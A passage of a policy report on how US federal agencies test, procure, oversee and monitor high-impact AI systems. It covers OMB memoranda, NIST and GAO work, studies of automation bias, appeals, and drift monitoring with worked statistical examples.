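A language model's summary of the medical evidence in a disability claim is harder to grade than a fraud score, which is either above or below a cutoff. Many different summaries can be good, and a bad one can leave out a diagnosis or invent one. Evaluators usually grade summaries with a rubric, a list of specific things to check in each output, and often have another language model apply it because human graders are slow and expensive.

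The automated grader also needs testing. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure what is easy for a machine to score instead of what they want to know. Overall agreement between the grader and people can mislead in the same way as overall accuracy. If 3% of summaries leave out an important diagnosis, a grader that never flags these omissions can still agree with human reviewers 97% of the time.

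Language models can also give different answers to the same question. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes tests of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The same agent often produced different outcomes when it repeated a task under identical conditions. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could make an agent fail or act differently. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly.

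The researchers call these findings preliminary, and they used a limited set of benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). The models are also at least a year old, so newer ones may be more consistent. But the researchers ran each task five times, and an agency could easily do the same with several wordings that its staff would use. The pattern of failures matters as much as the rate. If a model always fails on scanned forms, the agency can send those forms to a person, but it can't do this if the model fails on different cases each time.

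Repeating a question does not replace adding new ones. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which summarizes a February 2026 report, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the particular questions in a test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). An agency deciding whether to deploy a tool needs to know its generalized accuracy, because the tool will handle claims that were not in the test. The confidence interval for generalized accuracy is wider because the test may happen to contain easy questions. NIST analyzed 22 models and found that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An agency that paid more for the higher-scoring model in such a pair might not get better performance on new questions.

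NIST also gives an example of how an average can hide the pattern of failures. A set of models scored about 83% on two tasks, solving word problems about simple tables and judging whether logical arguments were valid. Compared with the logic task, the models were more consistent when a table question was repeated, but their performance varied more from one table question to another.

Public test questions can leak into a model's training data, which raises its score without making it more capable. The International Network suggests keeping questions or answers private. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST launched a voluntary program in July 2026 that tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text. Agencies can test with their own case files, which are mostly confidential and so unlikely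 to be in a vendor's training data. But a vendor may train on those files if an agency pastes them into a service whose terms allow training on customers' data.

Finally, many agencies use language models through a vendor's servers, so the vendor may be able to replace the version an agency tested without the agency installing anything. The agency should record the exact version, instructions and settings it tested, and repeat the test when any of them changes. Under M-25-21, the impact assessment must include requirements for reassessing a system after significant modifications, and monitoring after launch must detect unannounced changes.

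### NIST's guidance

M-25-21's testing requirement does not refer agencies to any technical standard. NIST has been writing guidance that could fill this gap, but it is voluntary and much of it arrived late. The comment period for AI 800-2, its draft practices for benchmark tests of language models, closed on 31 March 2026, three days before the deadline for agencies to implement the minimum practices. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three stages: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that such tests cannot meet every objective but considers them particularly useful for organizations short of time, expertise or money.

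AI 800-2 and the February report on statistics focus on language models, but many high-impact tools are risk scores or image classifiers. NIST's later draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is more useful for those tools because it covers ordinary statistical models as well as language models and agents. It introduces a four-stage method for building a test around an organization's own objectives. NIST published the draft in August 2026 and accepted comments until 6 October, six months after the deadline.

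NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also agreed in March 2026 to support testing for USAi. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, uses this platform to give other agencies access to several companies' models. GSA wants clearer and more consistent ways to measure AI before agencies use it, and ExecutiveGov reported that the work would include guidelines for assessments before deployment. Shared tests should save agencies from repeating basic checks on the same model, but each agency still has to test its own use, because shared tests cannot show, for example, how well a model summarizes one agency's disability claims.

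### What agencies can demand from vendors

An agency that buys AI can test it properly only if the contract allows it. M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when the agency renews or extends them. It mixes firm requirements with suggestions:

| Subject | What M-25-22 provides | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Testing bids | Agencies test proposed products before choosing one | Required "to the greatest extent practicable" |
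| High-impact uses | The contract ensures compliance with the minimum practices | Required |
| Independent evaluation | The vendor gives the agency enough access and time | Required, unless the agency lets the vendor do the testing |
| The vendor's own tests | The contract describes them and lets the agency share the results internally | Required |
| New versions | The vendor meets performance standards first, or restores the old version if the new one fails | Encouraged |
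| New features | The vendor notifies the agency before adding them | Agencies should consider it |

The weakest provisions cover updates, which are a particular problem with language models. An agency can comply fully with M-25-22 and still have a contract that lets the vendor replace a tested model without telling anyone. The right to share test results also covers only disclosure inside the agency, so the public may never see them.

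M-25-22 says that "high-impact AI" has the same meaning as in M-25-21, but then describes it as AI whose output is "the primary basis" for a decision, where M-25-21 has "a principal basis". A contracting officer who relies on M-25-22's narrower wording could wrongly conclude that a tool is not high-impact and leave the testing terms out of the contract.

For language models, agencies can also use OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04. It carries out the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. In every solicitation, agencies must request the vendor's acceptable use policy, resources for users, a way to send feedback, and model, system or data cards. These cards often summarize how the developer trained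 the model, the risks it identified and the model's benchmark scores.

Agencies can ask for more information if their planned use calls for it, including the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, accuracy scores on clear and ambiguous questions, the standing instructions that shape the model's answers, and any changes a reseller has made. OMB tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to reveal sensitive technical data such as the model's weights (the numerical values that determine its outputs). Black-box testing will therefore remain the normal method for commercial language models.

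These documents help an agency decide what to test, but they are a poor substitute for testing. A vendor's benchmark scores come from the vendor's own questions, and a model's political neutrality is little evidence of whether it can read a medical record. M-26-04 also expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### What GAO found in 13 acquisitions

GAO studied 13 AI acquisitions at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at GSA, and interviewed officials at the Commerce Department, which includes NIST. Officials at all five agencies had difficulty deciding how to test AI before and after awarding a contract. GAO chose the cases for variety, so they don't show how common each problem is across the government. But the same difficulty at five very different agencies suggests it is widespread.

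One cause was a lack of technical expertise. VA officials working on software that helps assess benefits claims said this had made it hard for them to write good criteria for comparing bids. Contracts were another cause. FEMA was in a hurry to buy a generative AI tool that helped communities write plans for reducing disaster damage, so it used an existing contract. Officials later found that the contract did not let them require the vendor to test the tool after the award. GSA's maintenance software came with a chatbot that the agency had not requested. Without a defined requirement, an agency has nothing specific to test such a feature against.

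Two programs found workable approaches to early testing. Maven, a military program that uses AI to identify potential targets in imagery, gave several vendors relatively small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger purchases. GSA ran models through reliability tests before awarding multi-year contracts for USAi, and its officials said continued testing helps them judge whether a new version justifies its often much higher price. Both approaches use competition between vendors to get evidence while the agency can still reject a product.

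GAO examined 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025, before M-25-22 was issued. The study therefore describes the problems the memorandum was supposed to fix and cannot show whether it has fixed them. GAO's summary of the memorandum may also understate the duty to test before an award. GAO lists this testing among the things agencies are "encouraged" to do, but under OMB's text they "must" do it to the greatest extent practicable.

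Agencies also failed to record what they learned from testing. VA did not document the lessons from SoKAT, even though it has several other AI acquisitions related to suicide prevention. FEMA did not document the weaknesses of its damage-assessment model before it decided to keep the vendor for another 12 months. Homeland Security officials reported in February 2026 that FEMA had since retired the tool. GAO recommended that Defense, Homeland Security, VA and GSA require staff to collect such lessons and share them through a repository run by GSA. All four agreed, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026.

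## Impact assessment, human oversight and appeals

Before an agency starts using high-impact AI, it has to write down why it wants the tool, what could go wrong and who accepts the remaining risk. OMB calls this document an AI impact assessment and requires it to have seven parts. Agencies don't have to publish the assessment, so outsiders mostly have to judge it from short answers in the AI inventory. Some of those answers suggest that the agency had not yet done an assessment, though a poor answer doesn't prove that the assessment behind it is poor.

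### The seven parts of the assessment

The table gives invented answers for the fraud-ranking tool at the home-repair loan program described earlier.

| Part | An adequate answer | An empty answer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and benefit | Staff now catch 12 of 20 frauds a week; the tool catches 18 and delays six fewer honest applicants | The tool improves efficiency |
| Data | Five years of loan files, including ZIP codes, which could act as a proxy for race; very few rural frauds | The data come from agency records |
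| Effects on privacy and civil rights | 32 honest applicants a week wait six weeks; the agency will release money for urgent repairs at once | The agency follows all applicable laws |
| Reassessment | Every six months, and before any new model version or type of loan | Periodically, as needed |
| Costs | The license, testing and investigators' time, set against the fraud prevented | The license fee |
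| Independent review | The reviewer's office, the evidence examined, each concern and the program's reply | Reviewed, no concerns |
| Risk acceptance | A signature, a list of the remaining risks and an expiry date | A signature |

The last empty answer would satisfy OMB's text, which asks only for the signature of the person accepting the risk.

When agencies describe an AI system's purpose in an impact assessment, OMB wants them to compare the system with their existing process, using specific metrics or qualitative analysis. Das and colleagues found that agencies justified AI mostly by efficiency. In its entry for Hurricane Score, a tool used in managing individual cases, DHS promised "more consistent and efficient case reviews". It also conceded that an inaccurate score could lead to stricter or more lenient requirements for a person. A useful entry would have estimated how often that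 happens and assessed whether officers made fewer mistakes without the score.

The data section must describe the data used to build, test and run the AI, explain how the agency collected and prepared them, and show that they suit the purpose. It must also describe any information about legally protected groups. In 2024, VA came close to this for its Care Assessment Needs Score. It listed sources such as laboratory results, medications and social history, and named race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status as features of the model. It also said the tool involved no personally identifiable information, a surprising claim for a tool that uses patients' medical histories and one a reviewer should question. In 2025, VA left all three answers blank. Other entries said only that the tool used demographic variables in compliance with the law, without naming them.

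Agencies' answers about harm were often the least informative. DHS wrote that the potential impacts of its AI-Assisted Resume Screening Tool "will be identified during AI Impact Assessment", although the tool was already in use. Existing tools had until April 2026 to comply, so this was not necessarily a violation, but DHS screened applicants before working out how the tool could harm them. Many Justice Department entries said that the case owner had relied on the department's "AI governance practices" but gave no findings. Another entry said that errors went to a "manual resolution queue" but did not explain how staff would recognize an error.

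DHS gave a more informative answer for its Passenger Security Assessment Model. It named false positives, false negatives and the possibility that the tool would disproportionately target certain types of travelers. But the answer was incomplete because it included no planned measures against these risks. It didn't say who reviews a flagged traveler or how anyone would notice a missed threat.

GAO convened experts who identified ten challenges in protecting privacy when agencies use AI, and found that OMB's guidance fully addressed only two of them, according to HSToday's *GAO: Gaps in Federal AI Privacy Guidance Prompt Call for OMB Action*. An AI system can reveal sensitive information from the raw data behind it, but removing data to protect privacy can make the system less accurate. OMB tells agencies to assess effects on privacy but doesn't specify the known types of risk they should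 consider, so an assessment can overlook one and still appear complete.

The reassessment schedule needs to list events that trigger a reassessment, as well as dates. Under OMB's definition, a significant modification includes a major change in where or why an agency uses the AI, even if the software stays the same. If the loan program began using its ranking tool on small-business loans, the program would have to reassess the tool.

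The cost section covers direct costs and any expected savings. Agencies often count staff time among the savings. One Justice Department office said publicly that it used AI to summarize complaints because it had limited staff. But checking the AI's work also takes paid staff time, and an agency that leaves this out of its estimate will overestimate its savings and probably assign too few people to do the checking.

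### How independent is the reviewer?

Anyone in the agency who did not help develop the AI can be its independent reviewer. This rule excludes very few people when the agency buys a finished product, because the vendor's staff developed it. On a literal reading, the reviewer could be the manager who chose the product, or someone who reports to the official who wants to deploy it.

An internal reviewer understands the program, can read confidential files and can start quickly, while an outside auditor would need months to learn how a disability claim works. But internal reviewers depend on the agency for promotion, and OMB gives them no protection if they delay a project that the leadership wants. OMB also does not require the program to respond to the reviewer's comments, so the official accepting the risk can sign without changing anything.

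An agency can make the review much more independent without using an outside reviewer. It could choose someone from its civil rights or privacy office, or from a different bureau, and give that person the raw test results as well as the finished assessment. It could also require a written reply to every concern the reviewer raises, so that a later auditor could see which warnings the agency received and why it went ahead.

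The order of the signatures matters too, because a risk acceptance dated before the review shows that the agency skipped a step. A security authorization, which every federal information system needs, does not replace these steps because OMB treats it as a separate process. It can cover a large computer system without anyone having examined the AI inside.

### Do people catch the AI's mistakes?

Many agencies answer questions about harm by saying that a person makes the final decision. Human review protects the public only if the reviewer notices when the AI is wrong and overrules it. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contradictory information, makes both less likely.

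*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to federal benefits work. The researchers gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organizations in Los Angeles a test of 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps. A control group of 31 worked without a chatbot and answered 49% correctly. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers fixed in advance how many suggestions were wrong. Caseworkers whose chatbots were 96% to 100% accurate scored 27 percentage points higher than the control group. Even those whose chatbots were 53% to 73% accurate scored eight points higher.

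The caseworkers were much worse at rejecting bad advice. On the questions used to compare right and wrong suggestions, people working alone scored 38%, and a wrong suggestion cut this by 18 points. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, by about two-thirds, even though most caseworkers would have got these right unaided. They also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between their chatbot's actual accuracy and their estimates of it was 0.04, where zero means no relationship.

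The caseworkers also rejected many correct suggestions, so even with a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. Gosciak and colleagues think the cause is a lack of trust. An agency could therefore truthfully report that staff and AI together outperform staff alone, even if its staff catch few of the AI's errors. Average performance matters when deciding whether to use the tool, but someone wrongly denied food stamps depends on the caseworker noticing the error.

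Experiments on discrimination have found similar results. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose candidates to interview in 1,526 résumé-screening scenarios. The résumés were of similar quality and signaled race through names and memberships. Without AI recommendations, people chose white and nonwhite candidates about equally. When simulated AI recommendations favored one group, people also favored that group, up to 90% of the time. Some people followed the biased recommendations even though they considered them poor or unimportant.

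Warning people that an AI could lead them to discriminate may not stop them from relying on it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or loan from each of 12 pairs, and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants performed. Some worked alone, some with an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some with an AI that used both. The researchers told the last group that relying on their AI might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how each characteristic affected its recommendation. This group still followed their AI as often as others followed the one that ignored gender and nationality. The European Commission (2025), whose research center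 ran the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

People can also notice an AI's mistake and fail to act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and then saw an AI's ratings, some containing planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Large errors were easier to spot, but the experts still missed almost half of the largest ones. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right, so spotting an error made little difference to whether they revised.

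Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced readers from about 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced readers from 82% to 46%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. A real product might fail less often, but rarer errors could be harder to catch because reviewers would have less reason to expect them.

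Other studies are more encouraging:

- *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured how often people dropped their first answer in an identification task to follow wrong advice. The rate was 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among cadets at the US Military Academy.
- *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine had used online workers with no stake in the task. When experts did something close to their real jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent.
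- In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a judgment against someone who had not responded. An AI assistant made them 6.0% more accurate and over 25% faster.

It would be unwise to apply any single error rate from these results to a federal office. The caseworkers in Los Angeles were professionals, but they were taking a test with no client waiting, and they said that only about half of the questions resembled their daily work. Government eligibility staff specialize in fewer programs, so they might catch more errors, though they might catch fewer when they have a full caseload. The results do show that trained staff don't always catch errors, so an agency has to measure how well its own staff catch the errors its own tool makes.

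### Training operators and designing the review

OMB requires agencies to train operators periodically and to make the training specific to the system, so general lessons about AI don't meet the standard. They may not offer much protection against AI errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Those who received sound recommendations scored 84.9%, while those whose recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the effect of the errors somewhat, but the effect was clearly still large.

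OMB also requires agencies to assess their operators, which may be the more valuable duty. Agencies could mix cases with known wrong recommendations into an operator's normal work and count how many the operator rejects, with a supervisor ready to remove the planted cases before they affect anyone. This would be a better assessment than a quiz on the user manual. If the loan program planted 100 such cases and its clerks caught 44, it would know that they probably catch between 35% and 54% of such errors. The usual statistic, how often staff overrule the AI, doesn't measure this, because a 2% rate could mean either that the tool is excellent or that clerks are approving its mistakes.

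Screen design also affects human oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer AI errors when a correction took extra effort. An agency that lets a clerk accept a recommendation with one click but requires a written explanation for rejecting it therefore encourages the clerk to accept. It could ask for a short reason in both cases.

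A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warnings by showing some of its 72 physicians ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. It is unclear which cue helped. A green light could also reinforce a mistake that all the models share.

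Staff also need permission to disagree with the AI. In interviews, the professionals studied by Gaudeul and colleagues asked for better guidance on when to override the AI, and said that they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) accordingly treats oversight as a problem of organizational design first and interface design second. For example, a clerk whose manager counts cases closed per hour has a reason to agree with the software, regardless of training.

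OMB asks for oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" and, when practicable, a fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm. It doesn't require a person to approve every output, because an automatic safety mechanism may have to act before anyone could respond. For the loan program, a fail-safe could release payment if no investigator has opened a flagged file within ten working days, so that honest applicants don't wait indefinitely when the office is busy.

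Agencies rarely describe oversight in enough detail for outsiders to judge it. In 2024, VA compared Nediser, one of its medical tools, to a radiology resident whose draft reports the attending radiologist reviews, which identified the reviewer and their expertise. In the 2025 entry, VA wrote only that the tool "always requires human in the loop". That year's inventory also no longer included the question about whether an AI could act without direct human involvement. Das and colleagues want agencies to record when the review happens, what evidence the reviewer sees, whether the reviewer can reject the output, and how much training and time the reviewer has.

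### Who will do the reviewing?

Time may be the hardest of these to provide. On 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an information technology program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because cuts had left the department without the staff or contract support to do it (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas would let AI agents work and report back, but only with minimal privileges, a good risk management framework and continuous monitoring of the networks and tools.

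He is right that checking everything is expensive. Suppose that the loan program's other tool recommends approval or denial for all 1,000 weekly applications. A clerk who spends a minute on each needs 17 hours a week, but can do little more than agree. Spending 20 minutes on each would take 333 hours, which is more than eight full-time jobs. As a compromise, the program could review every recommended denial properly and only a random sample of the approvals, so that the effort goes to the people with the most to lose. If the tool recommends 200 denials, reviewing them would take 67 hours, or less than two full-time jobs.

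Rojas's conditions are much better suited to computer security than to decisions about people. Minimal privileges limit the damage an agent can do on a network, but they don't protect a farmer whose loan application gets a wrong score, because the tool is permitted to produce scores. His remarks, as Will reported them, did not mention high-impact uses, and OMB's rules allow lighter oversight for other uses. A staff shortage does not exempt a high-impact use from the oversight requirement. An agency that can't provide suitable oversight must stop using the AI unless its Chief AI Officer grants a waiver.

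Officials from other agencies at the same event described different approaches. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection supported keeping humans in the loop. The National Institutes of Health is building shared infrastructure to apply policies and data rules to its AI tools. The National Nuclear Security Administration uses only specific models and monitors them continuously. The State Department gives new foreign service officers a training module on which tools to use and how not to use them. These measures could prevent some errors and so reduce reviewers' work, but none of them provides a person who can examine an individual wrong decision and reverse it.

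### Appeals without notice

If the first reviewer misses an error, the person affected may have to find it. OMB requires agencies, "when appropriate", to give people affected by an AI-enabled decision timely human review and a chance to appeal any negative impacts. Agencies can adapt an existing appeals process and should avoid placing unnecessary burdens on people.

OMB no longer requires agencies to tell people that AI contributed to a decision, except in pilots, where agencies must do so when possible. OMB acknowledges in its memorandum that people may not know AI was involved. The public inventory describes tools only in general, so people can't use it to find out whether a tool processed their file. Someone who receives a denial letter can still appeal, and may win if the letter shows an obvious mistake, such as the wrong income. But if they don't know about the AI, they have no reason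 to ask what score it gave, which data it used or how often it is wrong.

Existing appeals are good at correcting individual facts. An official can look at the file again, accept a missing document and restore a benefit. Three kinds of AI error are much harder to find this way:

- **Patterns.** If a tool wrongly flags rural applicants twice as often as others, each appeal looks like an isolated mistake.
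- **Harm without a formal decision.** An honest loan applicant who waits six weeks for a fraud check hasn't been refused anything. OMB's phrase "any negative impacts" is broad enough to include the delay, but a process that hears only appeals against denials would not.
- **Silence.** An AI tool can fail to recommend someone for help, and that person may never learn that there was anything to appeal.

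An agency could find more of these errors by recording which decisions involved AI and comparing how often officials reverse those decisions and others on appeal. People who appeal aren't typical, so the agency should also reexamine a random sample of cases that nobody challenged. Ideally, the official hearing an appeal should reach a view before seeing the AI's output, because the same automation bias could otherwise affect the second decision.

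The phrase "when appropriate" also lets an agency offer no appeal. In 2024, DHS reported that people could contest an outcome involving Hurricane Score through an established fallback and escalation process. In 2025, it reported that the law precluded an appeal, and didn't explain the change. DHS retired the tool in July 2026. The later discussion of legal tests covers whether the Constitution requires more than OMB does.

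Public feedback, the last of the minimum practices, has a similar weakness, since people can't comment on an AI tool they don't know about. OMB suggests requests for comment in the Federal Register, public hearings, post-transaction surveys and direct observation of people using the system. Direct observation is probably the most useful for a benefits website, because the agency recruits the participants and can see where they get stuck. Staff may be the best source of feedback on a tool the public doesn't see, such as a fraud score. OMB counts them as end users whose feedback agencies must consider, and an investigator who opens 50 flagged files a week could notice a pattern of false alarms long before any applicant does.

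## Monitoring a system in use

A tool that passed its tests can go wrong after launch, because the people it affects, the software and the staff's habits all change. OMB therefore requires agencies to keep testing high-impact AI while they use it and to have people review it periodically, "where feasible". Agencies must design the monitoring to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes to the system, its data or the context of its use. They must also act on the problems they find, and document the system and how they use it.

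An agency short of reviewers could argue that human review is not feasible. But OMB's requirement to design monitoring that can detect changes has no feasibility exception, so the agency would still have to monitor the tool in some other way. OMB sets no frequency, sample size or error limit. It leaves these details to agencies and tells each Chief AI Officer to establish processes for measuring performance.

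Agencies had little technical guidance on monitoring. In March 2026, a month before the deadline for the minimum practices, NIST published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The study draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Participants wanted standards, and one said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". The study catalogs such problems but does not prescribe a method, and it focuses on generative AI.

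The public can learn very little about agencies' monitoring. OMB's inventory instructions include only one multiple-choice question about it, which covers whether a process exists but not what the agency found. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register built from OMB's consolidated file for 2025, counts 445 high-impact uses. Agencies reported established monitoring for 40 and monitoring in progress for 87, and gave no answer for 318. Many blanks are legitimate because only deployed uses need an answer. The file also seems to omit later updates, since FedScoop reported in April that VA had filled in the answers for 90 deployed uses and said it complied. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, although its inventory listed the monitoring protocols as still in progress.

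### How a working tool goes wrong

Drift is a change in the cases a tool handles or in what the information about them means. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, distinguish three kinds. All three could affect the loan program's fraud-ranking tool:

- Covariate shift is a change in the incoming cases. If a flood raises the rural share of applicants from 10% to 25%, any weakness on rural files does more harm.
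- Label shift is a change in how common the outcome is. If fraud falls from 2% to 1% of the 1,000 weekly applications, the tool still flags 50 people, and at least 40 of them are honest.
- Concept drift is a change in what the same information means. If fraudsters learn to copy genuine contractors' invoices, an invoice is no longer good evidence of honesty.

The vendor can also change the tool. GAO found that agencies buy some AI as a service, with the vendor providing ongoing outputs, and contracts don't always require the vendor to give notice of updates. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was hard to keep up with rapid releases and to make sure they could monitor each new feature before using it.

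Staff may change how they use a tool even if the software stays the same. An investigator who read all flagged files in full during the first month may only skim them by the sixth. Employees may also use personal accounts to ask AI services work questions, which Rao and colleagues list as a blind spot for employers.

Finally, someone may use the tool for a new purpose. For example, a manager might start using fraud scores to decide whose home to inspect. The program tested the scores for choosing files to read, so it has no evidence that they work for inspections. Because the federal rules apply to each use separately, the agency would have to classify the new use before relying on it.

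### What counts as a significant modification

OMB defines a significant modification as an update to an AI application, or to the conditions or context of its use, that meaningfully alters its impact. The change must be large enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading to users, overseers or the people affected. Applied to the loan program, the definition might work like this:

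| Change | Significant? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor redesigns a menu | Probably not | The earlier test results still apply |
| The vendor replaces the underlying model | Probably, unless a retest shows little change | The test results describe the old model |
| The program flags 100 files a week instead of 50 | Yes | 81 honest applicants wait each week instead of 32 |
| Investigators stop reading flagged files in full | Yes | The impact assessment assumed that they would |
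| The rural share of applicants slowly rises | Unclear | Nobody updated anything, but the old results may now mislead |

After a significant modification, the agency must follow the reassessment procedure in its impact assessment, including any new tests. The Chief AI Officer must also reassess a waiver when the conditions of use change significantly. OMB's table of deadlines also lists a report on determinations and waivers 30 days after significant modifications, but the main text mentions 30 days only for granting or revoking a waiver.

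OMB does not require an agency to suspend the tool during a reassessment. The agency can avoid much of the problem with a planned update by running the old and new versions side by side before switching. Gradual drift does not begin on a known date, so only regular monitoring can reveal it.

### A monitoring routine

OMB does not prescribe a routine. A workable one for the loan program would be:

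1. Log each case, including the input data, the model version, any instructions, the output and the employee's decision. Add the outcome and any appeal later.
2. Every week, rerun a fixed set of test cases and compare the outputs with those from launch.
3. Every week, compare the incoming cases and scores with those in the original test.
4. Every month, draw a random sample and have reviewers decide each case before they see the AI's output.
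5. Draw extra cases from small groups, recommended denials and files just below the fraud cutoff.
6. Check the tool against real outcomes as they arrive.
7. Send any result beyond a preset limit to a named official who can suspend the tool.

Rao and colleagues note that a system's components often run in different places, which makes their logs difficult to combine. Logs can also contain personal information, so the agency has to limit who can read them.

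The program should report the extra denials and borderline files separately from the random sample. They probably contain more errors than average, so including them would make the tool look worse than it is and hide real changes in the overall error rate.

### Indicators that need no outcomes

The fixed test cases are the best way to detect unannounced updates. If an ordinary statistical model gives a different score for the same file, someone has changed the model, its settings or the way the system prepares the data. A language model's answers can vary without any update, so the program should run each case several times at launch to learn how much variation is normal.

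Drift in the incoming cases needs a different measure. The population stability index compares each category's current share of cases, *a*, with its share in the original test, *b*, and adds up the results:

PSI = Σ (a − b) × ln(a ÷ b)

A rise in the rural share from 10% to 25% gives an index of about 0.16. Lenders commonly investigate values above 0.1 and treat values above 0.25 as a major shift. For a continuous measure such as loan size, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions.

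Both methods require few resources, but they detect only changes in the inputs, as *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out. They would miss the copied invoices if the applications otherwise looked the same. In a simulation from *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision, the share of flagged cases that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the monitors that worked without outcome data gave a reliable warning. The paper therefore argues for finding such weaknesses before launch. The simulation shows that precision can fall without warning, but not how often this happens in practice.

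An index that shows no worrying shift is therefore not a reason to skip the human review. Dolin and colleagues propose testing for a shift in the data first, and testing performance only if there is one. That saves labor, but concept drift can damage performance without a shift in the inputs, so an agency that looked only for input shifts could fail to check performance when it was getting worse.

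### Outcomes that arrive late or never

In the same simulation, a monitor that used real outcomes raised an alarm soon after performance fell, as long as it received those outcomes without delay. A one-week delay postponed the alarm by several steps of about 1.7 days each. The simulation ended before any alarm when outcomes were delayed by months or years, which is realistic for mental health.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) expresses the problem mathematically by giving each case an observation time, which is when its outcome becomes known, or infinity if it never does. The agency can evaluate the tool only on cases whose observation time has passed, and these may be unusual. Simple fraud investigations close first, so a February report on January's closed files would mostly describe easy cases.

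The loan program can correct for this by grouping files by the month of the tool's decision and comparing the groups at the same age. It would judge each group after six months, so January's files in July and February's in August. In the meantime, it would have the reviewers' verdicts on the monthly sample, which are less reliable than a completed investigation but come much sooner.

An agency will never learn some outcomes unless it looks for them. The tool leaves 950 applications unflagged each week, and nobody investigates them, though two are fraudulent. If the program investigated 100 of these at random every month, it would find a missed fraud about once every five months. Checking applications just below the cutoff should find more, but would still miss frauds that the tool scores as very low risk.

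### How many cases to review

A control chart helps an agency distinguish a real change from ordinary variation. Suppose that the loan program's other tool, which recommends approval or denial, was wrong on 4% of cases in testing. The program reviews a random sample every month and plots the error rate. It investigates when the rate goes more than three standard deviations above 4%, where a standard deviation measures the normal variation between samples of that size:

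alarm limit = 0.04 + 3 × √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ n)

With 1,000 cases reviewed a month, the limit is about 5.9%. With 100, it is about 9.9%.

If the true error rate doubles to 8%, the larger sample will contain about 80 errors, more than the 59 needed for an alarm, and the chance of an alarm in the first month is about 99%. The smaller sample will contain about eight errors, fewer than the ten needed for an alarm. With that sample, the chance of an alarm is 28% in any month, and there is a 38% chance that three months will pass without one.

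If each review takes 20 minutes, 1,000 reviews a month take 333 hours, or about two full-time jobs, and 100 take 33 hours. About 216 reviews, or 72 hours, would give the program a roughly even chance of catching a doubling in the first month.

A program that can manage only 100 reviews can choose a different alarm rule:

| Rule for 100 reviews a month | Average wait for an alarm after errors double | Average time between false alarms |
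|---|---|---|
| Ten or more errors in a month | 3.6 months | 12 years |
| Eight or more errors in a month | 1.8 months | 21 months |
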